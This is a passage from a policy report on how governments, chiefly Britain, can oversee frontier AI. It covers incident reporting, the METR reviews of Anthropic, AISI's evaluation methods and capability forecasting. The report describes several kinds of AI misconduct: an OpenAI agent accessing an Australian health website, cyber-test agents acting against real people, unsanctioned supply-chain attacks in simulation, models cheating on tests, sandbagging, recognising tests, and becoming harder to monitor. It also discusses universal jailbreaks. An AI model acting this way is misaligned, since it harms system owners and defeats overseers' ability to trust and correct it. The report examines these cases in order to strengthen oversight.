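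*Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it notified officials after discovering the activity. It did, but its email came at least 29 days after the discovery. The preceding 54 days are in some ways more worrying, because OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done for most or all of that time. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Australia was responsible for its own internal delays, but a call from OpenAI to the right official would have avoided most of them.

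### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a second, less clear-cut case, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA".

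Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI answered the first question in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates. The statement mentions no other government.

Britain did find out about the weaknesses, and there was good reason for secrecy, since describing them would help attackers until people had replaced the affected systems. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister's office endorsed the American assessment that the risk might be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive. An alliance that passes on such warnings is valuable, but the British government learned of this risk second-hand,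 and there is no public sign that AISI's agreements with the two companies played any part.

This matters most when people have to decide how fast to act. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to newer, "post-quantum" encryption in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had previously planned. The National Cyber Security Centre has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. There may be sound reasons for the difference, but an outsider can't tell whether British officials set their timetable with the same knowledge as the companies.

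### What company documents can establish

A government could ask developers for their internal assessments instead of waiting for developers to volunteer them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show roughly what a government would learn.

Part of that report argued that Anthropic's models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were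 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Reading the internal document let the reviewers follow the argument, work out which parts of it supported the conclusion, and notice where the public version was too optimistic. But they could not confirm that the evidence was complete. They had only the report, so they could not search Anthropic's logs for something the company had overlooked, as it had overlooked the fourth cyber incident.

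Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's checks. That is reassuring about this review, but the public would probably never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

Anthropic gave METR much more information for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), including the private report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor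 of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Neither version was false, but an official who had read only the public one would have got the wrong impression of how close the threshold was.

METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found fault with the company's reasoning, concluding that the February edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

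Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October that it would give six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also said it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

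In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last point most weakens the comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's findings still have value, since several were unwelcome to the company that had given it access, but the company could end that access just when it became most useful.

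### What the law could require

British ministers have no law that would compel developers to provide any of this, and the AI bill they promised has not yet appeared. If they legislate, they could use several tools, and the two cases provide a rough test of each.

Mandatory testing, which the Lords urged in 2024 for the riskiest models, would have dealt with the 17 days in September. A company could not have offered a new model in Britain until AISI, or a tester it trusted, had examined it. Critics usually object to the delay and cost, which fall hardest on small developers, but a high threshold would exempt nearly all of them. A more serious limitation is that testing before release would not have revealed the Medicare breach or the cryptographic weaknesses, because both came from models running inside the companies.

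A reporting duty could cover those models by requiring developers to tell the government about large training runs, their most capable internal systems and their own risk assessments. This would take little extra work, as companies like Anthropic already write such documents. METR's experience suggests that officials should insist on the private versions and be able to ask for the underlying data.

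The Cabinet Office said in October that it was considering how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's regime for protecting essential services, such as hospitals and utilities. It promised to work out the details with the operators who would have to carry them out. The Medicare case shows why a duty on operators alone would be too narrow, since Services Australia apparently had nothing to report until OpenAI wrote to it.

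A legal duty on the developer to report would have worked better. British data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data. The same rule for AI agents would have required OpenAI to notify Australia by about 15 August, some 26 days before it did, and a named contact would have kept the message out of the public inbox. But the deadline would start only when the company discovered the incident, which took weeks in this case, so the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

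*Whistleblower protection* costs little and can reveal problems that a company would rather hide, but only if an employee knows about them. British employment law would also mainly protect people who work in Britain. That includes much of the staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but only a minority at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Inspectors with a legal right to read logs and question staff would have the kind of access that METR now has at Anthropic, but developers could not withdraw it. Staffing the inspections would be difficult, because placing six inspectors at each of five developers would take thirty specialists, nearly a third of AISI's technical staff. The inspectors would also be exposed to the same friendships and job offers that worry METR's critics. Inspections in California would need American consent.

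#### Technical verification

The tools described so far depend on people telling the truth or on inspectors catching them when they don't. Technical verification is meant to reduce that dependence by using hard-to-fake evidence to check a company's claims about how it trained or tested a model. In October Narayan said the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could contribute, and the Cabinet Office promised details in the coming months.

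Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, describes a demanding version. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and restrict research that made this limit easier to evade. They would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory to ensure they went only there, and fit devices that could detect whether the chips were training a model or running one. They would also let other states check all this.

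He acknowledges several ways it could fail. Smugglers may hide chips, and governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Engineers may learn to fool the monitors or to spread one training run across many small sites. Better algorithms could eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on hardware too common to track. Once such a model exists, it may be impossible to prove that its owner has deleted every copy.

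Britain could improve on the present position without comprehensive monitoring. Barnett notes that such monitoring matters less to governments that will accept lower assurance, for example by relying on companies to report results from their own safety frameworks. A developer might also prove, without revealing how its model worked, that the model it sold was the one AISI had tested. This would be useful even without an international agreement on compute.

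#### Secrecy, and the risk of driving companies away

Developers can reasonably object that giving more people access to an unreleased model makes it easier to steal. Anthropic and OpenAI say that they tightened security around their most capable models after the cryptographic discoveries. AISI has staff with security clearance and already handles such models, so the risk of theft justifies strict handling rules and a short list of recipients, but not withholding information from the government altogether. Information classified by the American government is a harder problem, because no British statute could make a company in San Francisco disclose a secret that Washington had told it to keep. For discoveries like those of December, the remedy is probably an agreement between the two governments.

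The other fear is that companies will respond to legal duties by launching late in Britain, or not at all, and by showing AISI less than they do now. Events in September showed that access can disappear, and the US government's role in keeping it suggests that companies may not make that decision alone. However, the European Union already has legal powers over general-purpose models, and the large American developers still sell there. Britain is a smaller market with less leverage, so a law that demanded much more than the European one would be risky.

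Ministers could limit the risk by first requiring companies to tell the British government promptly when one of their AI agents has broken into a British system. Companies would find this duty the hardest to refuse in public.

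## Testing models inside government

Once AISI has access to a model, its researchers use evaluations to turn general concerns about it into defensible measurements. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. It was AISI's first public account of trends across the dangers it studies, and AISI's own tests in 2026 have already superseded several of the findings.

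### From a danger to a score

Testers need safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, because they cannot let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it would succeed. For cyber-attacks, AISI often uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small, isolated computer system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". For biological weapons, it tests laboratory skills that have both peaceful and dangerous uses by having models answer open-ended questions and write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work.

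The choice of task limits what a test can show. The AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in April 2026 that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack.

Testers then need a human baseline. AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions, more than 280 of each, to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models did about 60% better than the biologists, which implies a score of roughly 61%. For cyber tasks, the baseline is usually how long an expert takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the institute timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied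 on experts' estimates for the rest.

The next job is elicitation, which means prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that the test shows its full ability. A model does better with good instructions and a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and use tools. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and testers use them as a rough measure of computing effort.

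Models give different answers to the same request, so one attempt is weak evidence of what they can do. For the 2025 report, AISI normally ran every task ten times. A model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 on that task, and AISI averaged these scores across all the tasks. It then calculated a standard error, the likely size of the error in the average, by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error is eight percentage points with 25 tasks and 14 points with eight. Running each task a hundred times would hardly reduce the standard error, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks AISI chose.

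Scoring is simple when the model either finds the flag or doesn't. For laboratory protocols, AISI uses other language models as graders. They give marks from 1 to 10, and a protocol marked below 5 lacks at least one essential component. AISI has checked some of these marks by having people try the protocols in a real laboratory, but it still regards the reliability of automatic graders as a significant problem. Researchers also have to look at what the model did, because a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that can't do it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faulty use of tools.

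### The results in 2025 and since

AISI reported these changes in December 2025, without naming the models:

| Area | Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
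| Loss of control | Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to defeat protections against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

#### Cyber

The report's cyber figures have gone out of date fastest. In 2025 models had only just begun to complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require at least ten years' experience. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time. The report defines apprentice-level tasks inconsistently, as requiring one to three years of professional experience in its glossary but less than one year in its list of milestones.

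Models also improved on the ranges. In the 2025 report, they were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages of one range but rarely completed the other two. By spring 2026, AISI was using The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Test results for an early version of a model can therefore go out of date before the developer announces another model.

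Those networks had weak defences. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. It imitates a company doing commercially sensitive research and has no deliberately planted attack route. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

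*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had to work out for themselves how to reach the goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range.

AISI listed many caveats. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection but no security staff, who might well notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. It was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real networks. The most awkward caveat is that, although AISI had planted no way into the network, it had accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected parts without first breaking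 into the outer machines. Real companies make such mistakes too, so the result is still good evidence of a large advance since April, even if the network was easier to attack than AISI intended.

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, AISI also measures how far such models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On single tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on cyber ranges it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with the closed models it matched.

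The 2025 report gave a similar lag of four to eight months, but it covered general ability and used outside data, so the two estimates don't establish a trend. The July figure is also not a forecast of how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. AISI reports that later in July it and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

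#### Biology and chemistry

Much of the 2025 evidence concerned how models help people with little training. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Models also outperformed experts at diagnosing failed experiments, but still could not design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

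In October 2026, AISI published two studies on whether developers of specialised biological AI tools can prevent their misuse. Some developers publish a paper about their tool but keep the code private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools from the paper or from its abstract alone. The researchers, from AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave four models the original training data and 12 hours on one graphics chip, with no internet access.

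All four models roughly matched a private molecule-design tool on the chosen measure. Claude Opus 5 also beat ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein-design tool, though probably by optimising for that one measure. None of the models clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Keeping a simple tool's code private therefore protects it rather poorly, at least when outsiders can get the training data, which the researchers supplied in these tests.

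This study also shows why routine evaluation steps matter. Given the full paper, Claude Opus 5 tried three times to reproduce RFdiffusion3, and its versions scored 7%, 60% and 1% of the original tool's performance, so a single attempt could have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to match the original, but when the researchers compared its output with known protein structures, they found that it had built a lookup table of those structures instead of training a model. They also checked whether the models were recalling published code from their training, and found moderate evidence that they were.

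The second study tested whether removing viral proteins from the training data could safeguard open-weight protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with and without those proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their other abilities largely intact, and it worked better on larger models. However, further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, with about $80 of computing time for the largest model. Filtering may deter a casual user, but it would do little to stop someone who had the data and knew how to train a model.

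AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) reports that the institute's chemical and biological team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The two studies suggest that withholding code or data causes some delay, but that officials should not rely on either as a permanent barrier.

#### Autonomy, safeguards and persuasion

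AISI's 2025 autonomy tests mainly measured what models could do. In self-replication tasks, models did well on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but much worse at copying themselves to new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Its 2026 tests increasingly examine what models will do without being told to. In April, AISI reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September, it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

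By the end of 2025, AISI had found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it had tested, meaning an attack that gets round a model's protections for a wide range of harmful requests. The expert time needed to find one had risen from ten minutes to seven hours, which showed that companies could make this much harder if they tried. But protection was uneven, and the most capable models were not reliably the best protected. In February 2026 AISI announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems, which makes expert hours a less stable measure.

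Developers also publish their own test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI chose the test. Officials can use AISI's tests to check such figures, but only if AISI and the developer measure the same thing.

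Persuasion is easier to test directly, since researchers can safely try to change people's minds. AISI measured people's political attitudes before and after conversations with different models. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade made more difference than size, and smaller open models trained this way could rival bigger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Yet in a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. In 2026 AISI extended this work to flattery and to whether AI systems tell users they are AI when asked. It found that flattery varied with how users phrased their messages.

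### From single tests to a trajectory

To show a trend, AISI has to give old and new models the same tasks under the same conditions. This is difficult because it also has to keep improving the test. For its July comparison of open and closed models, AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in its cyber suite so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. It checked that using all 96 tasks and a much larger computing budget would not have changed which models matched.

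Test conditions still tend to change over time. In its April results, the AI Security Institute gave older models ten attempts at the easier tasks and newer ones five. For the harder tasks, it set a limit of 50 million tokens, 20 times the limit for the easier ones, and compared only models since August 2025. These choices were sensible for testing what the newest models could do, but they make it risky to treat the April and 2025 scores as a single series. When institutes from several countries ran joint tests of AI agents in July 2025, the AI Security Institute cited an earlier lesson that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

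AISI's own incident in the summer of 2026 also made test results harder to compare over time, but for a different reason. After agents in its cyber tests acted against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These changes were necessary, but attackers have internet access, and a model that scores lower without it may be no less capable than its predecessor.

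Tasks that nearly every model can solve also have to be replaced with harder ones. If AISI replaces them all at once, it can't compare new scores with earlier ones. Keeping some old tasks alongside the new lets it run several models on both and see how the scores relate.

In the 2025 report, AISI combined results across models and removed company names, partly to show broad trends rather than rank developers. Many of its charts show only the best score so far, which can never fall, so they can't show that a company's latest model has got worse. Without names, readers also can't tell which company needs attention. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, and the tests of safeguards would be dangerous to publish in full. But AISI named the models in its main cyber reports of 2026 without obvious harm, which suggests that it could be more open about some of its other results.

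### What a score can miss

The most immediate problem is that models solve the tasks too soon. By May 2026, Mythos Preview could complete all six of the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite on every attempt. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, so the suite could no longer measure the model's ability beyond that. AISI kept the tasks usable by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI therefore knowingly understates what models can do in order to keep comparing them. Zero Energy has the same weakness after a single round of tests, because two models that always succeed differ only in time and cost.

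A low computing limit can also distort the apparent speed of progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, had already shown that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, found that raising the limits changed the apparent rate of progress at the frontier. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent, and that newer models gained more from the extra computing. A fixed limit therefore holds back the newest models most, which makes progress look slower than it is. AISI could report results at a range of token budgets instead of one, but this costs more, and models were still improving on The Last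 Ones even at 100 million tokens.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. For example, they may sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse than they could. AISI found in 2025 that models could do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of ordinary tests for models that reasoned openly about underperforming. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search could have missed models that sandbagged without writing down their reasons. AISI also tried detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

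It has become difficult to hide from AI systems that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI tested an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and took precautions to conceal its location. The agent still identified AISI and one of its human operators. In May, AISI had published a report on how AI systems could become harder to oversee. Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that this was happening with frontier models.

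Cheating usually raises test scores. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a July 2026 study took shortcuts or did things that the rules of a cyber test explicitly forbade. A model that finds the flag by a forbidden route has not shown the skill that the task was meant to measure. It may have shown a different skill, which still matters because an attacker would not follow the test's rules. Testers therefore need to report intended solutions and shortcuts separately. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps them follow what an agent did during a test.

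Even a perfect score does not mean that a criminal could use GPT-6.2 Astra to cause harm, because they would also have to get round its safeguards and past any defenders the victim had. The score could also understate the risk, because AISI did not measure how much further a skilled human could get by working with the model, as real attackers can.

The gap is probably widest in biology, where someone has to do the physical work. AISI said in 2025 that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better, though this may partly be because the most determined novices used it more. A separate trial that year, the Active Site study, found that models did not give novices the expected help in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and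 found that the models had often given wrong advice, although the usual explanation had been that novices lacked hands-on skill. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. A government that acted on the 2025 test scores might have moved too early, but the trial's findings are now dated too, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

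## Measuring trends and forecasting from them

AISI's tests show how fast models are improving at particular dangerous tasks. A minister drafting a law that may not take effect for years also needs to know how fast the field as a whole is advancing, and whether that progress is speeding up. Researchers estimate this in several ways, and the results can differ widely.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

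Outsiders like training compute as a measure because they can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. But a model's capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability the developer gets from each operation. Researchers sometimes multiply the two to get "effective compute". A developer that doubles the operations it uses in training, and also learns to reach the same capability with half as many, has quadrupled its effective compute.

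In December 2026 Anthropic showed that raw compute can be misleading. An article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a statement by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, that many had used far fewer, and that people usually guessed too high. At about the same time Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but still thought compute might be the most important resource for AI research.

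In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous contributor to the web forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) points out that McCandlish's figure includes all stages of training, and calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another contributor replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is fair, but a rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would still have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

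Any fixed threshold also weakens with time. If algorithms improve by the 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett cites, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now. That range is too wide to sensibly fix a threshold for 2028 in a law passed in 2027. Officials can still use compute to see which companies can afford to train and experiment on a large scale, but they can learn much less from it about what the models can do.

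### Benchmark indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and even a good one may be useful for only a year or two before models solve nearly all of it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. An index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare old models tested on easy benchmarks with new models tested on hard ones.

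The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Its top score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted data that had been held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem in steps before answering.

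Saying that progress is "twice as fast" is meaningful only if every unit on the scale represents the same amount of progress. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever the thermometer starts, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. An index can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Percentages have the same problem, because a rise from 2% to 4% may reflect as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. The acceleration is probably still real, because growth in METR's time horizon, which uses a different scale, also sped up in 2024, and two unrelated scales are unlikely to start exaggerating progress in the same year. But officials should distrust any claim that progress has sped up by an exact percentage.

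### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the results over the whole text. That average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and its exponential is the perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

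Developers seldom publish these figures because rivals can learn from them. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. He conceded that competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity itself had been falling by 2% a year and was now falling by 14%. The faster trend covers less than a year, and a model that has become much better at predicting code may not have improved as much at biology.

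Perplexity also does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so an official who watched only perplexity would have missed one of the largest recent advances.

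Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which would give them a reason to manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a crude example in which a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch that, but they might miss a subtler version. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because each uses its own text, though Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set. AISI could do this for Britain by keeping a secret collection of text and asking every developer to run its models on it.

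A confidential arrangement of this kind could also cover unreleased models. Anthropic's published chart included three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 机器之心.

### Time horizon

The time horizon is easier to explain to a minister, because its unit is hours of human work. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans took. In one common form of that curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). Here *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted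 chance of success is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, or do anything a person can do in that time, though people often read it in these ways. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, like a new employee, so an experienced colleague would usually be faster. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

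The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because the doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons, which stay the same when an error multiplies every horizon by the same amount. An error that grows with the length of the task could still distort the doubling time, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

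*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different distortion. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for models, so going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore probably less impressive than it looked. Frontier models passed 30 minutes before March 2025, so this does not explain the growth since then.

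### A worked projection

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues (2025) reported for METR that the best models had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. If the first figure is rounded to an hour, the horizon grew 27-fold in 20 months. The doubling time is the number of months divided by the number of doublings:

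T / log2(ratio) = 20 / log2(27) = 20 / 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months

Starting from 50 minutes gives 4.0 months, while Kinniment and colleagues give 3.6. One reason for the gap is that METR fits a line through many models, whereas this calculation uses only the first and last. The calculation also compares horizons measured on different tasks, since the 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set. By May 2026 METR regarded any horizon above 16 hours on its older tasks as unreliable, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 long ones.

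Projecting forward from 27 hours gives:

| Assumed doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 4.2 months | 200 hours | 1,400 hours |
| 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours |

The 12-month figures range from just over two 40-hour weeks of work to almost seven. After two years, the fastest projection is more than nine times the slowest. The government would need different policies for a model that can do two weeks of work, which is a useful assistant, and one that can do a year and a half of work, which could run a research project.

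The seven-month row is worth keeping, although on recent evidence it is probably out of date. A forecaster who applied it in March 2025 would have expected about seven hours by now, roughly a quarter of the true figure. But the growth rate was uncertain even before the latest acceleration. For models released since 2023, METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, with an interval from 129 days to more than 200, or about four to seven months.

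Time horizons also become less meaningful as they get longer. METR (2026) noted in January that people usually work together on tasks that take months, whereas its test tasks are all self-contained. None of them involved repeated exchanges with a human, so METR could not say whether a model with a three-year horizon would need a manager.

### How official forecasts have fared

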